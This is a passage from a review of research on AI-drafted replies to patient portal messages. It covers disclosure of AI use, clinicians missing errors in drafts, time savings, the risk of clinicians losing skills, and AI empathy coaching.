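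For *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) asked 275 Australians about AI-written summaries of medical consultations. Of these, 88% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed such a summary before sharing it, and only 3.3% disagreed. More participants agreed with this than with any other statement about the summaries. The participants were younger than Australian adults overall, and 71% had a degree, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole population.

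This seems to conflict with the experiments by Reis and colleagues, in which adding a physician to an AI label didn't improve ratings. But the Australians answered a direct question about review, while each participant in those experiments saw only one label and so couldn't compare labels. Patients may well find review reassuring and still prefer that a doctor write the message.

Zhou and colleagues also showed participants one summary by a clinician and one by AI. Participants strongly preferred the AI summary, including for empathy, but did little better than chance at identifying it. Patients who want to know whether software wrote a message probably can't tell from the text, so they need someone to tell them.

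These wishes are compatible with the small drop in satisfaction, about a tenth of a point, that Duke found when it disclosed AI use, because people can want a fact without reacting strongly to it. The surveys measure how many people want to know, while the experiments give a rough estimate of how much knowing changes their opinion of a message. Together they suggest that the case for secrecy is weak, since it denies most patients information they want in order to avoid a small drop in satisfaction.

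### Arguments for and against routine notices

The main argument for disclosure is that a clinician's name under a message implies that the clinician attended to the patient. Campos and colleagues add that patients treat disclosure as a sign of whether a health system respects them. The risk of later discovery strengthens the argument, because a patient who finds out from someone else can object both to the use of the software and to not having been told.

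Consent is a weaker reason for putting a notice on each message, because the software has already processed what the patient wrote by the time they read the notice. To give patients a real choice, clinics would have to offer it earlier, for example through a portal setting that lets patients ask for replies written without AI. Such a setting would also show how many patients object strongly enough to act, which average ratings can't show.

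Opponents of routine disclosure notices can argue that a clinician who approves a draft adopts its words. Doctors have long signed letters that someone else typed or wrote, and people don't generally consider the signature a lie. This argument seems right for factual text. "Your potassium is normal" is equally true whoever wrote it, and the clinician who checked it can answer for it.

They can also point out that clinicians never disclosed their templates. This argument has some force, but patients can usually recognize a template. A patient who receives three standard paragraphs about preparing for a colonoscopy won't think the doctor spent long writing them. An AI draft mentions the patient's knee, holiday and new tablets, details that normally suggest somebody was paying attention.

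The practical objection to putting a notice on every message is stronger. Patients would soon skip the notice, and it would be false on messages that the clinician wrote without a machine-written draft. It could then lower trust in human replies without telling patients which ones were human. This is a good reason not to add the same footer to everything, but a much weaker reason to tell patients nothing, because a clinic can explain its general practice once, in plain language, and label only the messages that began as machine-written drafts.

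### Does sympathy need more than facts do?

AB 3030 requires a notice on machine-written messages about a patient's health, but not on administrative messages, however emotional. For example, a clinic might use software to write to a widow, "I'm so sorry about your husband. We've moved your appointment to Thursday." Arguably, this message needs no notice, even if nobody at the clinic has read it.

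Laws on therapy come closer to protecting the sympathetic part of a message. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that Maine bars mental health professionals from using AI to make therapeutic communications. Manatt Health describes the ban more narrowly, as covering AI that communicates directly with clients, so it is unclear whether a Maine therapist may send an AI draft they have reviewed. From January 2027, behavioural health professionals in Arizona will need documented informed consent before providing services that involve AI.

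In an ordinary portal message, which is not therapy, "I'm sorry to hear that" is close to a formula, like "Dear" at the top of a letter. But a clinician can honestly send "I can see how frightening that night was" only after reading the patient's account of the night, which AB 3030's exemption doesn't clearly require. "I've been thinking about you since your visit" is a claim about the past, so reviewing the draft can't make it true if it isn't already.

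First-person sympathy therefore needs a stricter review than factual text, and this matters more than giving it a different notice. A clinician can check a potassium result against the chart, but to check a sentence of sympathy they have to read what the patient wrote and ask whether they would say the sentence to the patient in person. If they wouldn't, they should delete it, because a notice about automated tools at the bottom of the message doesn't fix the problem.

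## What clinicians do with the drafts: simulations and records of use

California's exemption for reviewed messages protects patients only if the clinician who reads a draft also catches its mistakes. Researchers can test this directly in simulations by planting errors and seeing who corrects them. Record-system logs cover far more messages, all of them real, but researchers can't tell from the logs whether a reply was right.

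### Errors that physicians sent on

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to check, edit and "send" to a fictitious patient. Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

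PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed the error in each of four faulty AI drafts. On average, the physicians missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits, so at least a fifth edited each one but left the error in. A log entry showing that a clinician changed a draft is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

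After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% thought them safe to use and 75% found them empathetic. Their confidence had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error.

The study is small, and its physicians knew that no patient was waiting, which may have made them less careful. Every physician had a draft for every message, so the results can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one. A doctor working from memory can also give outdated vaccine advice. A comparison with physicians who had no drafts would be most useful in the case of the child with ketoacidosis. Only five physicians spotted the problem. Some of the others might have thought of a stomach bug on their own, but a draft that already discusses one gives a busy reader less reason to consider anything else.

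### Replies that move towards the draft

A draft can also change a clinician's answer without containing an obvious error. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues asked six radiation oncologists in Boston to answer messages from invented cancer patients and then to edit GPT-4's drafts into replies they would send. The physicians judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency wrong. The study took place in 2023, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

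The findings on how the drafts affected physicians' replies may be less out of date. Replies that the physicians wrote themselves averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts didn't differ significantly in content from the originals, but they differed clearly from what the same physicians had written unaided. The drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to include an instruction to come in, urgently or otherwise, or the doctor's next steps, and more likely to include general education, advice on self-care and a plan in case things changed.

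The physicians also agreed more on the clinical content of their replies when they had drafts. Agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That could be an improvement, because six specialists who barely agree can't all be giving the best answer, but it could also mean that all six accepted the same mistake. Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians were adopting the model's assessment of the patient, when they were supposed to use the model to express their own.

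### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead a clinician to pass on a false statement or overlook something the machine left out. Omissions are probably harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that readers have a wrong statement in front of them but must recognize for themselves that something is absent. In the study by Biro and colleagues, the drafts omitted the possible blood clot and the ketoacidosis, though every sentence about stomach viruses could have been true.

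Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their simulation became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, and that complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. A nurse who has approved 50 good drafts has little reason to read the 51st closely. More than one in five of the simulation's drafts was faulty, but a well-configured modern tool should produce far fewer serious errors. Reviewers would then encounter such errors less often and might be even less prepared for them.

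Chen and colleagues also mention anchoring, in which people's judgements stay close to the first answer they see. Anchoring doesn't require trust in machines, and a colleague's draft might have the same effect. If anchoring explains much of the shift in clinicians' answers towards the drafts, then warning them about AI won't help much. Having them decide on an answer before they see the draft might help more, though it would make the tool less convenient.

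Review works in some settings. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can check such notes against what somebody said, but a draft reply has no original, so the reviewer has to work out the right answer and compare the draft with it, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

Specialists who edit a machine's draft can produce a better answer than either would alone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Tailor and colleagues with questions about the retina. GPT-4 answers edited by retinal specialists scored higher for quality than the specialists' own answers or any chatbot's. The questions were short, factual and in the specialists' own field, which is close to ideal for a reviewer.

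### Does kind prose hide mistakes?

A fluent, sympathetic draft plausibly gets less scrutiny than a blunt one, but this is still conjecture, since neither Biro and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared warm and plain versions of the same faulty draft. The physicians in Baltimore and Washington mostly found the drafts empathetic and mostly missed the errors, but a physician could overlook a misspelled drug name in a draft of any tone.

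Some evidence suggests that tone affects the earlier decision of whether to use a draft at all. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes an analysis of more than 55,000 messages at NYU Langone Health in New York. Staff there were more likely to use drafts that sounded slightly more human and empathetic. Physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to warmth. If warmth makes staff more likely to use a draft, it will also lead them to use some faulty ones. These findings don't show that staff read warm drafts less carefully after choosing them.

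Warmth might even make some reviewers more wary, since some physicians in a San Diego pilot disliked the drafts' "overly nice" tone. Researchers could test this cheaply by planting the same error in a warm draft and a plain one, assigning the drafts to reviewers at random, and comparing how often reviewers catch the error in each.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

In live use, clinicians reject most drafts. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. Use varied widely by job, from 11% for the four primary care nurses to 44% for the eight primary care pharmacists.

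The 75 professionals at NYU Langone in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used almost the same share of drafts, 19.4%, between October 2023 and August 2024. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts. Hu and colleagues describe two more pilots. Use was 12% in the pilot by English and colleagues, and it rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in the pilot by Afshar and colleagues during a follow-up period after nurses joined.

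*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in Groningen in the spring of 2024. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of the replies. Use varied from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, although every specialty had the same prompts.

Of the 529 replies that clinicians began by clicking "start with draft", only 227 kept more than 10% of the draft's text. That is about a quarter of all 919 replies. Some clinicians may have clicked the wrong button. In the 227 replies, a median of 86% of the draft's words appeared. The figure of 227 may be too low, because by the same measure 58% of the draft's words also appeared in the replies that the study classed as keeping almost nothing, compared with 16% in replies that clinicians wrote from a blank page.

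Clinicians also rarely send a draft unedited. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In the Biro simulation, physicians used 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts this way, perhaps because they had to work from the draft, while clinicians in a real inbox can ignore one that looks wrong. Ignoring such drafts removes some of the faulty ones before anyone edits them, but those that remain look right, and reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

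### What clinicians keep and what they change

Counts of matching words don't show which words physicians kept. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the report on the San Diego pilot, prints a few drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. In one case, a patient who was losing weight on a prescription drug was about to travel to Thailand, and the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose in stock. The draft contained an offer to prescribe that dose and a suggestion to discuss it at an appointment first. The physician replied that they were worried the dose was fairly high and couldn't be split, and asked what the patient thought.

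The draft also included a promise to review the patient's records and decide whether more blood tests were needed. The physician did the review and reported that none seemed necessary before the next appointment. Almost everything else in the reply was courtesy, which the physician left unchanged: good wishes for the Fourth of July, gladness that a billing problem was over, and "Safe travels to Thailand". In the reply about the sore elbow, described earlier, the physician kept only the sentence expressing gladness about the knee.

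In both cases the physician corrected the medical content and sent the software's pleasantries unchanged. Good wishes about a holiday are unlikely to harm a patient, but if this is the usual pattern, clinicians give the least attention to the sentences meant to show attention to the patient. One physician in the pilot liked the "empathic tone" because "it makes me feel better sending it", which benefits the physician and may or may not benefit the patient.

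The Dutch paper has an example of the opposite. A patient who had been ill with norovirus, a stomach infection, asked when to do a stool test. The two-sentence draft confirmed that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after symptoms and recommended waiting that long. The clinician's reply began, in translation, "How annoying that you have had stomach flu. Hopefully you have recovered a bit."

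The clinician's reply went on to name the test that the patient was due to have, recommend waiting four weeks, explain what would happen if the result was high, and wish the patient well. It was both warmer and more specific than the machine's, which shows that the machine's draft isn't always the more sympathetic one. One published example isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and a Dutch prompt from 2024 may have called for less sympathy than an American one.

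### Time, workload and evening work

Vendors and hospitals hoped above all that drafts would save time. The largest study so far, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, appeared in JAMA Network Open in 2026. It covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025, and Epic's tool arrived in December 2024, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*. The table compares its results with those of the smaller studies.

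| Site | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | The pilot with the weeks before it | No significant change in time per reply |
| UC San Diego | Physicians with and without access to drafts | Reading time up 21.8%; no significant change in replying time |
| Columbia | Replies after and before the tool arrived | Turnaround time up 8.6% |
| Columbia | Replies with and without use of the draft | Turnaround time down 29.5% |
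| NYU Langone | Replies with and without use of the draft | Median of 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Groningen | Replies that kept more than 10% of the draft and replies from a blank page | Median of 153 seconds against 157, not a significant difference |

Researchers find time savings when they compare replies that used a draft with replies that didn't, but no saving, or even a delay, when they compare periods or physicians with and without access to drafts. Clinicians choose when to use a draft, and they probably do so for messages that are quick to answer anyway, or when they have time to answer. Comparisons of access avoid this problem, so they are a better guide to what a hospital gains by switching the tool on. The Columbia figures support the headline of Overton (2026), *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, only for replies in which clinicians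 used the draft.

The time clinicians spend reading also gives some evidence of how they check the drafts. In Groningen, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took 53 seconds to begin their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. Adults read about four words a second, so the extra 19 seconds were enough to read a typical Dutch draft of about 50 words. In San Diego, the median reading time rose by only about five seconds after the tool was introduced. That isn't enough to read drafts as long as the two printed in the paper, which are 103 and 160 words, though physicians there may have ignored many drafts or read them later while editing.

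Clinicians make some edits for mundane reasons. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall. Drafts from newer models should need less correction. Cao and colleagues asked clinicians to rate how much editing each draft would take on a four-point scale. Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, and those from the two hospital-managed systems averaged about 1.4.

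Clinicians often feel relieved even when the drafts save no measurable time. At Stanford, average scores for the mental burden of the work fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and exhaustion scores also fell. But the study by Garcia and colleagues had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys. The average clinician also used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks. So few drafts seem unlikely to have reduced exhaustion by much, and optimism about a new tool, or the summer, may explain part of the change.

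At Columbia, the tool did not significantly change the overall share of replies that clinicians sent after hours, but it seems to have changed which messages received after-hours replies. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft was associated with a 3.67 percentage point lower share of after-hours replies. For messages that arrived in the evening or at the weekend, it was associated with a share 4.52 points higher. Yesil attributes this to ready-made drafts making it easy to answer from home. The results depended on how the researchers defined working hours. If the results hold up, clinicians are approving some of these drafts at the end of a long day, when they may be least likely to notice what a draft leaves out.

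### Missing evidence about patients

These live studies all followed clinicians, and none appears to have measured whether patients understood the replies, trusted them, followed the advice or came to harm. The pilots in the review by Hu and colleagues mostly measured use, time and clinicians' opinions. A pilot by Yan and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied inflammatory bowel disease) came closest to measuring patients' responses. Five patient advisors rated drafts for tone, quality and whether they answered the question, and their ratings improved as the team revised the prompt. But the advisors were stand-ins, and nobody followed the patients who had written the messages. Memorial Hermann's count of follow-up messages does concern real patients, but it has the limits described earlier.

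Hospitals sometimes describe how patients react to AI-drafted replies without having measured it. The study behind UC San Diego's press release *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication* measured reading time, replying time, reply length and physicians' views. The release nevertheless states that patients appreciate and understand the longer, more compassionate replies. It later says that further analysis is needed to gauge how beneficial patients find the added empathy and length.

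### An illustrative calculation

The number of faulty replies that reach patients depends on how often clinicians use drafts, how often the drafts are faulty and how often clinicians miss the fault. No study has measured all three in one place. The following calculation combines figures from different studies with invented ones, so it illustrates how the rates interact but doesn't estimate the number of faulty replies in any real clinic.

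Suppose a clinic answers 1,000 messages and has a draft for each. Clinicians start from the draft in 20% of cases, as at Stanford and NYU. Of those drafts, 8% contain an error that could seriously harm the patient, close to the rate in Chen and colleagues' assessments. Clinicians miss two thirds of the errors, as in the Biro simulation. The number of faulty replies sent is then

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.08 × 2/3 ≈ 11.

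The other rows in the table assume a better model that makes serious errors in only 2% of drafts.

| Scenario | Drafts used | Faulty drafts among them | Share of errors missed | Faulty replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model, low use | 200 | 16 | 2/3 | 11 |
| Better model, low use | 200 | 4 | 2/3 | 3 |
| Better model, high use | 800 | 16 | 2/3 | 11 |
| Better model, high use, less checking | 800 | 16 | 4/5 | 13 |

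If a better model leads clinicians to use four times as many drafts, the number of faulty replies returns to its original level. If clinicians also check less carefully because the drafts are usually good, the number ends up higher than it was originally, even though each draft is much safer.

The better model may still be worth using. In the high-use scenarios, clinicians would otherwise have written another 600 replies themselves, and some of those would have been wrong too. If 2% of drafts contain serious errors and clinicians miss two thirds of them, about 1.3% of the replies based on drafts are seriously wrong. If clinicians make such errors in more than 1.3% of the replies they write alone, using drafts makes patients safer. The studies above don't report how often clinicians make such errors on their own, and a hospital needs that rate as much as the drafts' error rate to evaluate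 its tool.

Several of the assumptions are probably wrong in known directions. Clinicians discard drafts that look bad, so the drafts they use should contain fewer errors than average. The messages in Chen and colleagues' study came from invented cancer patients and were riskier than those in a typical inbox, which also makes 8% too high. However, the calculation leaves out drafts that clinicians read and then discard, which can still influence their replies.

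### Clinicians write and the model edits

In the arrangement Luo and colleagues tested, a physician writes the reply and a model then adjusts its tone, so there is no danger of the physician anchoring on the machine's assessment. All the patients in their 163 exchanges had had their prostate removed. The physicians' replies were short, averaging 66 words.

Two language models acting as judges preferred the edited replies to the physicians' originals for empathy in more than 90% of comparisons. The models' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of three patients who had had the same operation, so this is weaker evidence than ratings by patients would be.

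The edits also changed the medical content of some replies. Llama 3.1 was given a simple prompt asking for more empathy and the same meaning, and two urologists found possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies in 32 of the 163 replies it edited. Of these, 13 recommended follow-up that the physician hadn't, and 11 contained speculation or factual errors. Four added false reassurance or needless alarm, and another four added irrelevant advice, such as a remark that a more cushioned seat can help.

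Asking for more warmth increased the share of medical facts in the edited replies that the physician's text did not support. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most faithful of the models they compared, edit physicians' replies at three levels of empathy. The physician's text supported 91% of the medical facts in the edited reply at the ordinary level, 80% at "high" empathy, and 78% at "extreme" empathy. The model kept the physician's own facts about equally well at every level, so the drop came from facts it added.

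Short replies lost the most accuracy in editing, apparently because the models added material as if the replies were incomplete. When Mistral edited the longer replies, the originals supported 88% of the facts, compared with 65% for the shorter ones. Editing is therefore riskiest for the brief replies that seem to need warmth most, though Gemini at the ordinary level stayed accurate at every length.

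A stricter prompt that ruled out additions did better. The edited replies kept 99% of the physicians' facts, and the originals supported 93% of the facts in the edited replies. But that result comes from only the 14 messages for which general medical knowledge was enough to write an answer. The judges generally found the stricter prompt's replies less empathetic than the simple prompt's, but warmer than the physicians' own.

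In a few cases, the model's editing made a reply less empathetic by removing the physician's references to earlier conversations with the patient. Those references were evidence that the physician remembered the patient, and a sentence about understanding the patient's concerns does not easily replace them.

This arrangement has one clear safety advantage: the reviewer has an original to compare with. A physician should notice an unfamiliar recommendation in their own reply more easily than an omission in a machine's draft, although the urologists in this study were looking for errors and were not working through an inbox. Software can make the same comparison. The automatic fact-checker that Luo and colleagues built caught about 91% of the problems the urologists had flagged. It did worst on false reassurance, catching only half of a handful of cases, perhaps because a sentence can reassure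 a patient too much without stating any new medical fact.

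## Whether drafting tools weaken clinicians' communication skills

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work. To review a draft properly, a clinician has to know what a good reply would look like. If years of approving drafts erode that knowledge, review will get worse as clinicians come to depend on the tool more. The worry that drafting tools cause deskilling combines three claims that need different evidence.

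Experienced clinicians who use drafting tools may get worse at writing to patients because they do less of it. *Ontological deskilling* summarizes earlier accounts of deskilling among physicians, in which skills weaken as people lose chances to repeat a task and have their mistakes corrected. To show that this happens with drafting tools, researchers would need replies that the same clinicians wrote unaided before and after a long period of using drafts, and replies from similar clinicians who never had drafts.

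Trainees who rely on drafting tools may never learn to communicate well with patients. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that overreliance on AI may be especially harmful for early-career physicians, who learn through experience. To test this, researchers would have to train one group with drafts and another without, then assess both with the tool switched off. Comparing trainees' skills before and after they use the tool wouldn't be enough, because they have little skill to lose.

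The remaining claim is that drafts reduce clinicians' attention to patients. A clinician who can still write a thoughtful reply may stop thinking about the patient because the caring words are already on the screen. They would then have less reason to try to feel real concern, the deep acting described earlier. This lapse should end when the draft is removed. Researchers could test for it by randomly showing or hiding drafts and then asking clinicians what the patient had written.

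The evidence so far is all indirect, because no study appears to have followed clinicians' own writing or empathy over time with and without drafts. A health system could run such a study with existing methods. Shetty and colleagues built their coding scheme on messages from 2018 to 2023, so many of them predate drafting tools, and researchers could score later replies the same way. They would also have to switch the drafting tool off at random, because otherwise clinicians choose which messages to answer without it.

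### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The nearest clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, a very different task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether it was on or off, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

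Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a tool become less focused and motivated without it.

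But the study was observational, and the AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra workload could explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed. The study also lacked data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they look for polyps. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly due to luck.

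Another result is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, although randomized trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or they were busier or had patients with fewer adenomas to find.

A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

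| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Also, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

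The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI when they were tested, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make the Polish result look more like a lapse in attention than a lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this reading, in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. This offers little reassurance to a hospital that intends to keep its drafting tool, because its clinicians, like the Polish doctors, will still be using AI.

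The little evidence on learners is mildly encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study covered only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, bases its case for lost skill on the Polish study alone and classes the finding as a signal, meaning it needs further testing. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, also told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

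### From polyps to messages

The effect of polyp-detection software on doctors' skills is a poor guide to the effect of drafting tools, and it isn't obvious whether the comparison overstates or understates the risk. Polyp software only marks possible polyps, and the doctor still does the examination. A drafting tool supplies the interpretation, the advice and the sympathy, so it replaces more of the clinician's work and might weaken skills more.

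However, clinicians practise communicating all day in visits and phone calls, while endoscopists look for polyps only during endoscopy. It is unknown whether talking to patients maintains the skill of writing to them. Clinicians in several of the pilots also left most drafts unused, so they still wrote most of their replies. They may also have less skill in written empathy to lose, since Shetty and colleagues found that clinicians' replies seldom expressed empathy.

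A decline in communication skills would be harder to notice than a decline in polyp detection. Pathologists can confirm that a polyp was an adenoma, and endoscopy units routinely track detection rates, but nobody routinely tells nurses when their replies miss what a patient is afraid of.

AI's effect on clinicians also depends on the task. Sánchez found good evidence that it improves detection in mammography and colonoscopy. But in the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis in the review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Replying to a worried patient is much more like open-ended diagnosis than like detection.

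### Suggestions during writing

AI can also make people's own writing more empathetic. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial with 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer-support platform. After brief training in empathy, each user wrote replies to ten real posts, and 139 of them could also ask an AI tool for suggestions.

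The tool suggested edits to what the person had already written, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", and the writer could accept, reword or ignore them. On an automatic empathy scale from 0 to 6, replies from the group with the tool averaged 1.77, which was 19.6% higher than the 1.48 average in the group without it. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies from the group with the tool 47% of the time and the other group's 37% of the time, and rated the rest as equal.

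The gain was larger, at 38.9%, among people who said they found such replies hard to write, though the researchers did that analysis after the fact. About 70% of participants said they felt more confident afterwards. But the trial didn't test whether they wrote better once the suggestions stopped, so their confidence may not reflect improved skill.

### Coaching after writing

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) report a newer experiment in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. They had 968 American adults hold three short text conversations with a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job or a parent. After each of the first two conversations, some participants got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched a short training video, some got both and some got neither. Participants then wrote their messages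 in the next conversation without help.

Compared with no training, the video raised scores for expressed empathy by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the two together by 1.26. These are large effects for a session of about 20 minutes. Participants gave less unsolicited advice, validated feelings more and asked more questions. They rarely copied the coach's phrases, and their replies did not become more like the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in AI-written sympathy.

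Improvement varied a good deal among participants. Only 21.6% of those with a coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without training. GPT-4o did both the coaching and the scoring under the same framework, so some of the gain may come from learning what earns a high score. As a check, people compared pairs of conversations, and their preferences mostly agreed with the model's scores. With the average gain from coaching, an independent reader would prefer the later conversation about two thirds of the time.

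Clinics would need to adapt the coaching. The scoring penalizes unsolicited advice, but patients who write to a clinic have usually asked for advice.

Participants in the experiment also judged their own empathy poorly. After their conversations, 87% thought they had clearly shown understanding, but the scoring model's ratings matched that judgment in 9% of cases. People who described themselves as more empathetic didn't write more empathetic replies. If clinicians judge themselves as badly, surveys asking them whether drafts have weakened their skills will reveal very little.

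### What builds the skill

Communication teachers have long combined expert demonstrations, role-play and supervised practice. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites meta-analyses in which practice with actors playing patients improved communication and confidence. This training is difficult to provide because actors and supervisors are expensive.

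Feedback made a large difference in an experiment with 94 novice counsellors. All of them practised with simulated patients, but only a randomly assigned group got AI feedback on their replies. That group asked better questions and reflected back more of what the patient had told them. The counsellors who practised without feedback became less empathetic, by 0.52 standard deviations, and finished the training 0.72 standard deviations behind the feedback group on empathy.

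Louie and colleagues think practice alone backfired because of how the simulated patients responded. The patients objected when a counsellor pushed solutions on them, but reacted the same way whether or not a reply was empathetic. The counsellors therefore learned to make fewer suggestions and gradually stopped trying to be empathetic.

Clinicians probably learn from a clinic inbox in much the same way. Patients write again if a reply doesn't answer their question, but may say nothing if they find it cold. If so, experienced clinicians who use drafts are giving up practice that wasn't improving their empathy much. A trainee whose supervisor reads and corrects their messages has more to lose.

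People can also learn from good examples, so drafts might help clinicians write better. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) describes three large online experiments on professional writing. People who practised with AI later wrote better without it than people who had practised alone, and those who only saw AI-written examples improved as much as those who practised with AI. However, the tasks were not medical, and people also pick up the faults in examples. Drafts contain plenty of validation and very few questions, so a trainee who learned from them might sound kinder but find out less from patients.

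The table compares three ways of using AI by what each gives the clinician to learn from.

| Use of AI | Practice | Feedback | Examples | Latest test of unaided empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching after the reply | Clinician writes everything | Comments on their own words, with reasons | Short suggested phrases | Minutes later |
| Editing the clinician's reply | Clinician writes the first version | Only what they can infer from the changes | Alternatives to their own sentences | None |
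| Full drafting | Only when they rewrite or discard the draft | None | A complete reply, before they have written anything | None |

Tools that draft the whole message are the worst for clinicians' skills because they remove practice without adding feedback. Editing tools are better if the clinician reads the changes and thinks about them. The tone-editing system tested by Luo and colleagues could teach this way, but a physician who accepts every change with a click would learn little. Suggestions made during writing carry another risk. Louie and colleagues cite studies in which such help distracted learners or made them depend on it, and sometimes left them worse off when it stopped.

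Researchers also don't know whether coaching produces lasting gains. Kumar et al. and Louie et al. both tested people in the same session as the training, and neither study included practising doctors writing to their own patients. Sharma et al. note that the effects of empathy training usually fade. One good session therefore probably won't protect a clinician's skills through years of using drafts, though regular coaching might.

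### Time and energy for visits

Defenders of drafting tools can accept some loss of writing skill if clinicians have more time and patience for patients in person. On this argument, a doctor who doesn't spend the evening writing sympathetic messages has more of both for the patients they see the next morning.

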